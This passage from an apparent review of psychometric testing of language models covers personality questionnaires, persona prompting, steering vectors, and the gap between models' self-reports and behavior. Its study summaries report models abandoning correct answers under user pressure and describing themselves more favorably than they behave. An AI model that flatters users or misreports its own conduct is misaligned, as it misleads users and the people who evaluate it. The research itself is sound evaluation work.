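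The 11 other scales gave similar results. For example, Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity, and people show the same pattern. The same characters completed these questionnaires too. Serapio-García and colleagues recognized that this shared method could explain the agreement, so they also compared the scores with social media posts that the models wrote.

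### Shaping a trait with adjectives

Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to change trait levels through prompting. They compiled 104 adjectives that mark high or low levels of the Big Five and combined them with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to define nine levels per trait. Combining each level of each of the five traits with each of the 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts.

For 11 of the 12 models tested, the prompted level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. A high correlation can occur with a small effect, as with steerability in the bilogistic study. Mistral 7B Instruct had a correlation of 0.80 on extraversion, but its median score rose only from 2.32 at the lowest level to 3.10 at the highest. Flan-PaLM 540B's median rose from 1.07 to 4.98, almost the whole scale.

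Traits that the prompt did not mention stayed relatively stable, though conscientiousness and neuroticism moved more than the others. This is better discriminant evidence than the correlations between questionnaires, because the researchers changed one trait and observed the rest. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's median scores at the extremes were 1.75 points apart when a prompt targeted only agreeableness, but 0.64 apart when the prompt set every trait.

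The adjectives in the prompt also overlap with the questionnaire. The agreeableness adjectives include "cooperative", and one item is "I value cooperation over competition". A model can choose the answer that fits its character just by understanding the prompt, so the experiment tests reading comprehension at least as much as whether the questionnaire detects a disposition.

### Whether the biographies build in the correlations

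The 1,250 profiles raise a similar objection. The same biographies appear in both questionnaires, and some of them describe personality outright. One character is usually very shy, and another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A model that uses this information consistently will give the shy character a low extraversion score on both questionnaires. A simple program that rated sociable statements 4 when the biography mentioned friends and 2 otherwise would produce two perfectly correlated extraversion scores, although the program has no personality.

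The profiles are also far from independent, since each biography appears in 25 of them. If each of the 50 biographies counts as one observation, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.83 to 0.94, which is still high. But Mistral 7B Instruct's correlation of 0.28 has an interval from about 0.00 to 0.52, although the study reports it as significant at p < 0.0001. A few biographies are near-duplicates, so the true intervals are somewhat wider. Serapio-García and colleagues considered the profiles too repetitive for factor analysis, and the same repetition affects the correlations.

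Defenders of the method can reply that the prompts don't produce agreement by themselves, since the base model Llama 2 70B received the same biographies and its matching scales had an average correlation of 0.00. Most of the biographies also contain no personality words. To answer two tests consistently as a gardener who bakes pies, a model has to infer what such a person is like and apply that inference to hundreds of statements. Ye and colleagues accept the results as evidence of a valid "synthetic personality" that varies with the assigned persona.

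The reply succeeds for claims about characters, because the study shows that the questionnaires can distinguish between characters played by a capable instruction-tuned model. It doesn't show that they can distinguish between models, since the correlations for GPT-4o come entirely from variation within that one model. To show that, researchers would have to correlate the two questionnaires across many models in their default state, after removing response bias.

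### Interventions on internal representations

Changing a model's activations tests the causal premise more directly than giving the model a description to act out. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, prompted models to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two conditions is a vector for the trait. Adding the vector while a model writes makes its text more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes the text less so. During this steering, the prompt doesn't have to mention sycophancy, so the effect can't depend on the model following an instruction.

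Such an experiment is both an experiment and a measurement, and it can fail as either. Lin's dual-validity framework combines the requirements for the two. The measurement needs the five kinds of evidence from Messick's tradition. The experiment has to meet four conditions:

- internal validity: the intervention, and nothing that changed along with it, caused the effect
- external validity: the effect also appears with other prompts, tasks and models
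- construct validity of causes and effects: the intervention changed sycophancy itself, and not only flattering vocabulary
- statistical conclusion validity: the analysis does not, for example, count 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 independent participants

In this framework, stronger claims need more evidence. Using a model to classify texts may require only accuracy and reliability. Calling a model sycophantic also requires construct validity. Using a model to simulate people requires a match with human data, and using it to explain human thought requires evidence that its internal processes resemble those of people.

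Chen and colleagues scored free text with a language-model judge, so their results don't validate any questionnaire. To validate one, researchers could add a caution vector to a model and give it a balanced caution scale. In an invented example, the mean answer to forward items rises from 3.4 to 4.0 and the raw mean for reverse items falls from 2.8 to 2.2. By the formulas for balanced scales, the trait estimate rises from 3.3 to 3.9 while the bias stays at 0.1. If both means had risen by 0.6, the vector would have changed only the model's tendency to give higher answers regardless of what the items say.

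A vector that can change a score may not be the reason scores normally differ. Alcohol makes many people more talkative, but differences in extraversion don't come from differences in drinking. To find out whether a vector explains an existing difference, researchers could remove the difference along that vector and measure the scores again. Suppose a model scores 2.6 on caution and its fine-tuned version scores 3.8, a gap of 1.2. If setting the fine-tuned version's activations along the vector to the original model's level reduces the gap to 0.3, about three-quarters of the gap depends on what the vector represents. If the gap stays at 1.2, the vector did not produce it, even though changing the vector can affect the answers.

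This method works best for versions of the same model. Unrelated models represent information in different ways, so their vectors have no common unit, and researchers cannot simply set two models to the same level. Even if a caution vector moved the questionnaire score in the expected direction in each of 20 models, researchers might still not know whether a model that scores 4 is more cautious than one that scores 3.

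## Whether test scores predict what a model does

A developer may not care whether a model's test score reflects a real trait, as long as the score predicts how the model will behave. Criterion validity is how well a score predicts behavior observed outside the test, which psychologists call the criterion. For a sycophancy questionnaire, the criterion could be how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

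### How measurement error limits prediction

The questionnaire score and the measure of behavior both contain error. If these errors are unrelated, they increase the variance of each measurement but leave the covariance between them unchanged, so they lower the correlation. Spearman's attenuation formula of 1904 gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

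The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest correlation a researcher can expect to observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.90 and the ratings of behavior have a reliability of 0.35, the cap is √(0.90 × 0.35) = 0.56. A true correlation of 0.60 would then appear as 0.34. Even a perfect questionnaire would raise the cap only to √0.35 = 0.59, so the researcher should improve the measurement of behavior first.

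Dividing an observed correlation by the cap gives an estimate of the true one, so an observed 0.20 becomes 0.36. The correction also widens the confidence interval. With 25 models, the 95% interval for an observed 0.20 runs from −0.21 to 0.55, and the correction stretches it to −0.38 to 0.98. The formula also fails if the errors in the questionnaire and the task are related. A response bias that affects both can produce a correlation even when the trait and the behavior are unconnected.

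### Human questionnaires and behavior in tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, then tested the models on tasks from psychology. In a card game, a model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, and more cards meant more risk. Other tasks measured stereotyped word associations, the accuracy and consistency of a model's confidence, and whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after seeing a user's opposing opinion. The researchers used studies of people to predict how questionnaire scores would relate to behavior. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks.

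They then counted how often the relationship in the models had the expected direction, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness, and no trait differed significantly from chance. Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was the only individual model that did clearly better than chance. About 24% of the relationships were statistically significant, but only 52% of those had the expected direction.

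These percentages are weaker evidence against trait scores than they appear. Each model's 27 runs combined three system prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions, and the analysis gave each prompt and temperature its own baseline. Most of the remaining variation was random differences between repetitions. The questionnaires and tasks ran in separate chats, and randomness in one chat can't predict randomness in another. The reliability of this variation is therefore close to zero, which keeps the highest possible correlation between scores and behavior close to zero too, even if more agreeable models are always more sycophantic. Even a real trait effect would also be unlikely to produce a perfect score. In people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviors, and with a correlation of 0.20, 27 independent runs would show the right direction only about 84% of the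 time.

The study's persona experiment avoids this problem by deliberately creating large differences. Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable and tested whether the instruction was detectable from their scores. It was clearly detectable from self-reported agreeableness, with logistic regression coefficients of 3.6 to 4.4. The coefficients for sycophancy were only −0.05 to 0.32, depending on how the researchers wrote the persona. A self-regulation persona also changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

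Jung and colleagues compared models with one another, which is closer to how people use trait scores. They paired each of their three questionnaires with an ordinary task:

- For sexism, models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers compared how often stereotyped words appeared.
- For racism, models recommended neighborhoods to white and Black users, and the researchers compared how well-off those neighborhoods were.
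- For morality, models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

The questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, and valuing fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37. Neither correlation is statistically significant, however, because with 17 models the size of a correlation has to exceed about 0.48. The questionnaires did not predict behavior on the tasks. Their correlations with behavior were weakly positive or negative, and those for sexism and racism were negative, so models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous.

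One model could not follow the task instructions, which left 16 models from five families. That is too few to establish that the true correlations are negative. If they are, random error can't explain it, because random error moves correlations toward zero but doesn't reverse them. Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, a low score may reflect how well the model recognizes a sensitive question.

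A questionnaire could also fail to predict a task because the task doesn't reflect the trait, even in people. To address this, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) first tested the tasks for *ActTraitBench* on people. They kept 11 tasks whose results correlated with the matching part of a Big Five questionnaire, at 0.21 to 0.53 or slightly higher, in samples of 47 or 94 people. They replaced failing tasks over three rounds, which probably inflated these correlations somewhat. They then compared self-report with behavior in 14 language models, scoring both on a five-point scale. The average squared difference was 0.445 for people and 1.541 for the largest Qwen3 model, or typical differences of about 0.7 and 1.2 points.

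The squared difference between self-report and behavior measures how close the two scores are, but it doesn't show whether one predicts the other. If every model's behavior score were exactly one point below its self-report score, the squared difference would be 1.0 even though the two would be perfectly correlated. A small difference also doesn't guarantee that self-reports predict behavior. The smallest Qwen3 model had a squared difference of 0.189, lower than people's, because both of its scores stayed near the midpoint.

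Behavior may vary too much for a single score to match it. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between questionnaire scores and behavior in scenarios based on the same psychological material. Behavior also varied over an average range of 23.4 points, depending on whether a model was making its own decision, giving advice or carrying out a task.

Four explanations for the poor predictions remain:

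- Human trait words may not describe the ways in which models differ.
- The questions may be too general to predict a particular behavior.
- The measurements may be too unreliable.
- A model's description of itself may have little connection with what it does.

### A questionnaire written for models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras tested the first explanation by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". 240 of the items are rated for agreement on a five-point scale, and the other 60 are scenarios with a choice of responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a fresh chat each time.

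Factor analysis of the 240 rating items led to five factors, which kept 100 of the items:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests
- boldness: giving original and opinionated answers
- verbosity: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help

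Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor. The loadings were almost identical in the first 15 and last 15 runs, but both halves came from the same 25 models, so the similarity doesn't show that new models would produce the same factors. The choice of five factors was also partly a judgment, because parallel analysis suggested 19. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor changed substantially.

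To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers. Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated answers from its own developer's models. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Reliability of people's ratings | Corrected for unreliability | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
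|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Vocabulary meant for humans can't fully explain this weak correlation, because these items describe what chatbots do.

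Unreliable ratings are less likely to explain the lack of a strong positive correlation for guardedness than for responsiveness. For guardedness, the confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.49 to 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, by dividing by √0.62 = 0.79, gives −0.62 to 0.20, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely. People could see which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match people's ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. For responsiveness, the upper end of the corrected interval is 0.67, so a substantial relationship remains possible.

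Verbosity is the only factor on which self-reports and human ratings agree, and the evidence is weak. Their correlation of 0.40 has a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Self-reports may reflect a tendency to add unrequested material, which people notice but word counts don't measure.

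Another result suggests that the rating format is part of the problem. The scenario items covered the same topics as the rating items, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. Two kinds of self-report that disagree this much can't both predict behavior well.

### When judges and people disagree about validity

The choice of rater changed the conclusion about responsiveness. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language-model judges (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.72), but at 0.18 with human ratings. A researcher who used only language-model judges, a known source of error in scores, would have concluded that the responsiveness scale predicts behavior.

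Part of the difference may come from noise, because the judges rated every answer and people rated only 300. Correcting for the unreliability of the human ratings raises their correlation with self-report from 0.18 to 0.26, about half the judges' 0.53. The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but this was one uncorrected test among several. Contreras also checked whether a single factor could account for all three sources. If it did, self-report and human ratings should correlate at 0.31 or higher (0.53 × 0.59). The observed 0.18 is lower, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

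Surface features don't seem to explain the agreement between self-report and judges. The correlation rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The judges and the models under test may have learned a similar idea of what a good assistant is, which would lead them to use words such as "helpful" in the same way.

### Asking about the behavior itself

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual questions are too general to predict behavior. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts what people do from their intentions, their attitudes, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. These questions are about a specific behavior, such as turning over cards carefully in the card game. In people, stated intentions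 correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

The experiment crossed three choices, each with two options. The questions were general or specific, the questionnaire and the task ran in the same chat or in separate ones, and variation came either from sampling settings and system prompts or from 30 personas. Eleven models completed tasks on honesty, sycophancy, risk-taking and implicit bias.

In the same chat, answers to the specific questions predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking with correlations of 0.22 to 0.67, while the best Big Five correlations on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Unreliability doesn't explain this difference, because the average alphas under the same sampling settings were similar, at 0.61 to 0.72 for the Big Five traits in the comparison and 0.52 to 0.71 for the specific scales. General questions are therefore part of the problem.

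Separating the chats changed the results much more for some tasks than for others. The table shows the correlations for the specific questions, using intention for sycophancy, risk-taking and implicit bias, and attitude for honesty. It also shows how well self-reports in the shared chat correlated with self-reports in separate chats, and the same for behavior. If we treat these last two correlations as reliabilities, the attenuation formula gives a rough upper limit on the correlation between self-reports and behavior.

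| Task | Same chat | Separate chats | Stability of self-report | Stability of behavior | Approximate cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

For sycophancy, the self-reports were fairly stable but the behavior was not. Several models almost never gave in after answering questions about independent judgment, because the questionnaire had acted as an instruction, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh chat. A sycophancy test given in the same chat as the task can therefore make a model look consistent and safe when it is neither. For honesty, by contrast, the self-reports predicted behavior almost as well as the stability of the measurements allowed.

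The result for implicit bias is strong but reversed. Models that expressed a firmer intention to avoid stereotypes under a given condition produced more of them. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show it more. That interpretation is generous, because the usual correlation in people is weakly positive. Including implicit bias lowers the average correlation in the same chat from 0.40 to 0.25.

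Personas made self-reports more stable in most cases but did not restore their ability to predict behavior. In separate chats, the correlation for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and the one for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Of the 11 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B had reliably positive correlations overall in separate chats, with or without personas.

All of these correlations describe variation within one model. The specific questions came in two versions that named opposite ways of behaving, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. Most of each model's roughly 54 observations differ only in version or sampling settings, so a high correlation mostly means that a model endorses the approach it then follows. A model could do this by describing what assistants usually do, without any information about how it differs from other models. Kocielnik and colleagues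 also state that self-reports track behavioral differences between models and can help in choosing one. The results from Jung and Contreras suggest the opposite. With 11 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant.

### Whether the description is about the model

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) directly tested whether a model's self-description contains information about that model. It used nine evaluations, each divided into conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or university subject, and the measure was how often a model abandoned a correct answer. Twelve models predicted their own rates, and the researchers correlated the predictions with the measured rates across conditions.

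| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Showing a model the exact questions removes most of the generality problem, at least in single-turn tests, but the correlation is still only 0.24. Noise in the measured behavior doesn't explain the low correlation either, since these predictions typically reached only 27% of the highest correlation possible given that noise. A model's answers also matched other models' behavior almost as well as its own (0.25 and 0.27). The answers seem to reflect something about how AI assistants behave in general, but little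 about how each model differs from the rest.

The word "you" did change the level of the answers. When a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. If the size of this shift varies between models, a ranking based on self-reports will partly reflect how favorably they describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar studied where each model behaves worse rather than which model is worse overall, so their correlations don't measure the criterion validity of an ordinary trait score. They do show that more specific questions and better measurement may not be enough to make self-reports informative about a particular model.

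A self-report scale can still be a good measure of self-description. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) developed a 48-item questionnaire with one scale for warmth, absorption and meaning, and another for distress, loss of control and admissions of flaws. Alphas ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across three versions, and scores taken eight months apart correlated at 0.93. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quarter of models that claimed the least distress endorsed the distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a typical person. These models can readily produce such statements but withhold them when speaking about themselves. Plisiecki and colleagues limit their claims to how models present themselves and leave open whether the training that suppresses these statements also changes what the models do.

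## Measurement invariance between people and models

Studies of language models often report that a model is more agreeable or less neurotic than the average person. Such comparisons require measurement invariance, which means that people and models with the same amount of the trait are equally likely to give each answer. The usual formal definition comes from William Meredith's work of 1993. A set of items is invariant if

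F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

for every set of answers x, trait level θ and group g, where F is the cumulative distribution of the answers. The two groups can still differ in how much of the trait they have.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance with the linear model from the beginning, plus an intercept νᵢ (nu), which is the average answer to item i when θ is zero:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢθ + eᵢ

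They then check how much of this equation is the same in both groups. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Level | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | The general pattern, but no scores |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the trait is related to other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
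| Strict | Error variances | The spread of raw scores and their correlations |

If the errors are normally distributed, strict invariance amounts to Meredith's full definition.

A claim that models are more extraverted than people compares averages, so it requires scalar invariance. The three extraversion items from the first example show why. Suppose people and models have the same average extraversion, and both average 3 on every item, except that models average 1.5 on "Start conversations" because chatbots normally wait for the user to write first.

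| Item | Loading | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Start conversations | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Don't talk a lot (reversed) | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The models score half a point lower. With an average loading of 0.7, a researcher who assumes invariance would conclude that the models are 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 standard deviations less extraverted, but the whole difference comes from one intercept. The same intercept could also hide a real difference, since both groups would average 3.0 if the models were 0.71 standard deviations more extraverted than people.

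A researcher can detect this problem because the other two items show no difference, but some shifts are undetectable. If a bias toward socially desirable answers raised the models' answers on the three items by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.35, the data would look exactly as if the models were half a standard deviation more extraverted, because each shift is half the item's loading. Passing a test of scalar invariance therefore doesn't rule out a bias that affects every item in proportion to its loading.

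The standard test is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well this model reproduces the correlations in the data. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than assuming the items are unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit, so lower values are better. Sühr and colleagues use the common standards of at least 0.95 for CFI and at most 0.06 for RMSEA. If the model fits in each group, the researcher forces the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, then the error variances. Under a common rule, each level of invariance holds if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) applies this rule to a questionnaire for people.

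*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) ran this sequence of tests on men and women simulated by a language model. CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at metric, 0.932 at scalar and 0.931 at strict. The drop of 0.021 at the scalar level is about twice the usual limit, so average scores for the simulated men and women can't safely be compared. The small drop at the strict level doesn't establish strict invariance, which also requires equal intercepts.

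### The Big Five Inventory-2 in three models

Sühr and colleagues released their study in 2023 and published it at a conference in November 2025. They gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 under three conditions, collecting 100 questionnaires from each model in each condition:

- The model played a persona and answered every item in a fresh chat.
- The model played a persona and answered all the items in one chat.
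- The model had no persona, but the researchers preset its answer to the first item, and it answered the other 59 in the same chat.

In people, principal component analysis of this questionnaire gives five clear components, one for each trait, with forward- and reverse-keyed items loading in opposite directions. No model showed this structure under any condition. GPT-4's responses partly separated forward- from reverse-keyed items, and Llama 2's responses with a preset answer gave only two components.

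The confirmatory analyses gave the following results for personas that answered in one chat. All figures except alpha are CFI values, and the first three columns are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
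| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

CFI was the same or lower when the personas answered each item in a fresh chat. Alpha did not reflect the poor fit, since Llama 2 had the highest alpha but the worst fit for a single factor.

The fit for human data also falls short of the 0.95 standard in every column, and GPT-4 matches it when each trait has one factor. The two diverge when the factor model becomes more realistic. Dividing each trait into three facets (for extraversion, sociability, assertiveness and energy level) raises the human fit to 0.90. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree makes the human fit acceptable or nearly acceptable, but with that factor the analysis failed to reach a solution for any language model.

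The drop in GPT-4's fit from 0.78 to 0.55 is suspicious, though. If the facets can correlate, the one-factor model is a special case of the three-facet model, so adding facets should hardly lower the fit. The facets in the analysis of the language models were probably uncorrelated, or the estimation went wrong. With 60 items and 100 questionnaires, even a correct model also tends to look worse than it would in a large sample. The human figure for all five traits comes from a different questionnaire, the 50-item IPIP.

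Sühr and colleagues conclude that the inventory is not invariant between people and these language models. They did not run a multi-group analysis, because it makes sense only if the factor model fits each group separately. Their conclusion therefore rests on a failure of configural invariance, which is tested before loadings or intercepts are compared.

### Does the result hold for other models and respondents?

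A factor analysis can use variation across repeated runs of one model, across different models or across personas, and each of these tests something different.

*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on the 60-item HEXACO questionnaire and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For each of the other two models, answers to different dark-trait items had too little in common to form factors. On HEXACO, the human fit was mediocre (a CFI of 0.75), the GPT-3.5 solution contained impossible correlations above 1, and the GPT-4 analysis reached no solution. In exploratory analyses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost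 entirely of reverse-keyed items.

GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which alone would have suggested a safety problem. But its scores on all four dark traits also correlated positively with honesty-humility, at about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations run from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, like those in people, at −0.22 to −0.24, so a researcher who looked only at scale scores might have taken them as evidence of validity.

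A pattern found between people need not appear across runs of one model, so Peereboom and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that human-like traits may not exist in these models. They reply that the dark traits should correlate negatively with honesty-humility even within an individual, but such a correlation can reverse, as the example of refusals and warnings showed.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Personality Without Persons?* by treating each model as a respondent. They gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they were practically one dimension. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the score variance.

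Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. Mixing the two kinds of model could therefore produce correlations between traits that are unrelated within each kind, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation. If half of the models were instruction-tuned, the training would have to shift each of two unrelated traits by about 6.8 within-group standard deviations to make them correlate at 0.92, which is plausible only if models of the same kind hardly differ from one another.

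The results for personas are more favorable. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested invariance directly with Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each model received information about a real person and answered a personality questionnaire as that person. The information came in seven versions, ranging from demographics alone to extensive survey answers.

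Zhang and Ma used network analysis, which treats items as connected points instead of effects of a latent trait. Configural invariance then means that the items form the same clusters in people and models, and metric invariance means that each item is as well connected within its cluster in models as in people. On the 44-item Big Five Inventory, Gemma 4 reproduced the five human clusters with all seven versions of the information it was given, gpt-oss-120b with four, DeepSeek with three and Qwen with one. Demographics reveal little about someone's personality, so Gemma's clusters probably come largely from what it learned about how such statements go together.

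No comparison on this inventory reached metric invariance. More than half the items differed, and many were more strongly connected in the simulated answers than in the human answers. On another questionnaire, the NEO-FFI, fewer than half the items differed, but people's answers didn't form five clean clusters.

Zhang and Ma did not test scalar or strict invariance. They argue that the simulated answers vary too little for these levels to hold, even if the loadings are equal. But low variance alone doesn't rule out invariance. If the simulated people simply differ less in the trait, invariance can still hold, because it concerns answers at a given trait level. If the model instead halves each answer's distance from the midpoint, the loadings halve as well, and invariance already fails at the metric level. Either way, the network results don't justify comparing the average scores of people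 and models. Zhang and Ma also used some of the human answers to correct each item's average. This adjustment to the intercepts largely removed the differences in average trait scores, but it hardly made the simulated individuals more accurate, since the correlations between simulated and real answers to an item barely improved.

Other studies of simulated respondents have also produced mixed results. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) gave a 44-item questionnaire on learning strategies to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large. Gemini's answers came closest to the expected dimensions, with some discrepancies. They also describe a 2024 study by de Winter and colleagues in which 2,000 personas written and played by GPT-4 showed a clear five-factor structure on a ten-item questionnaire.

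Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models in the role of Lithuanian employees with the employees themselves. For a questionnaire on work engagement, they measured the similarity of the loadings with Tucker's φ:

φ = Σλᵢλᵢ′ / √(Σλᵢ² × Σλᵢ′²)

This index, φ, is high whenever all the loadings are positive. For loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in one group and 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 in the other, φ is 1.45/1.49 = 0.97, although the strongest item in one group is the weakest in the other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore compared each φ with its values after shuffling the items. For 10 of the 37 models, φ was no higher than shuffling would produce. This doesn't prove those models' loadings were wrong, because shuffling changes φ little if all the items have similar loadings.

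### What failed invariance implies

Bai and colleagues argue that these failures do not make human personality tests meaningless for models, because invariance often fails between groups of people too. They cite research in which CFI for extraversion and openness was generally below 0.90 across countries, and a study that found only configural invariance for the NEO-FFI across cultures. In their view, a strict test of invariance requires simulated people to resemble real people more closely than people from different cultures resemble one another. They also consider such a test useless for tracking progress, because it rejects both poor and fairly good simulations.

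The objection is partly fair, because researchers hold models to a standard that people don't meet (the human CFI values were 0.71 and 0.75), but that doesn't make the scores comparable. When invariance fails between countries, psychologists often find that most items still work the same way and adjust for the rest. Bai and colleagues mention a comparison of 12 countries that researchers could still make after such an adjustment. The adjustment needs a shared factor structure, which the models in the earlier studies lacked. Bai and colleagues measure progress by whether simulated traits change with age as they do in people, and this also depends on invariance. If the loadings differ, equal changes in score may not be equal changes in the trait.

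Meredith's definition applies only to groups that have the trait. If models have no extraversion, there is no θ at which to compare their answers with people's, and invariance is undefined. Researchers can still test statistically whether one equation describes both sets of answers. If it doesn't, the scores are not comparable. The items may work badly for models, the trait may have a different structure in them, or models may not have the trait.

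Passing the test wouldn't show that a language model has a personality either. A short program that generated answers from the human intercepts, loadings and error variances would satisfy strict invariance without having one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found something close to this. On their overall index of similarity to the human data, a purely statistical simulation scored 0.82 and the best language model scored 0.81.

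A test can work for comparing models with one another even if it isn't invariant between models and people. Contreras's questionnaire on habits such as adding disclaimers doesn't compare models with people, so it needs invariance only among models, including between a model and its successor. A human inventory can be defended the same way, but only with evidence that it distinguishes models. The 3% that Zierahn and colleagues found is discouraging, although it also depends on what else varied in their data.

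### Tests made for AI and the case for human ones

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, and that interpreting the scores as human traits is a mistake about what kind of thing is being measured. They compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. A psychological test is calibrated on a defined population, and the relation between its items and the trait may not hold in another.

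They also object that comparing average scores can rarely disprove the claim of human-like personality. Human averages on the Big Five Inventory-2 lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, close to what a model would score if it gave every item the same answer.

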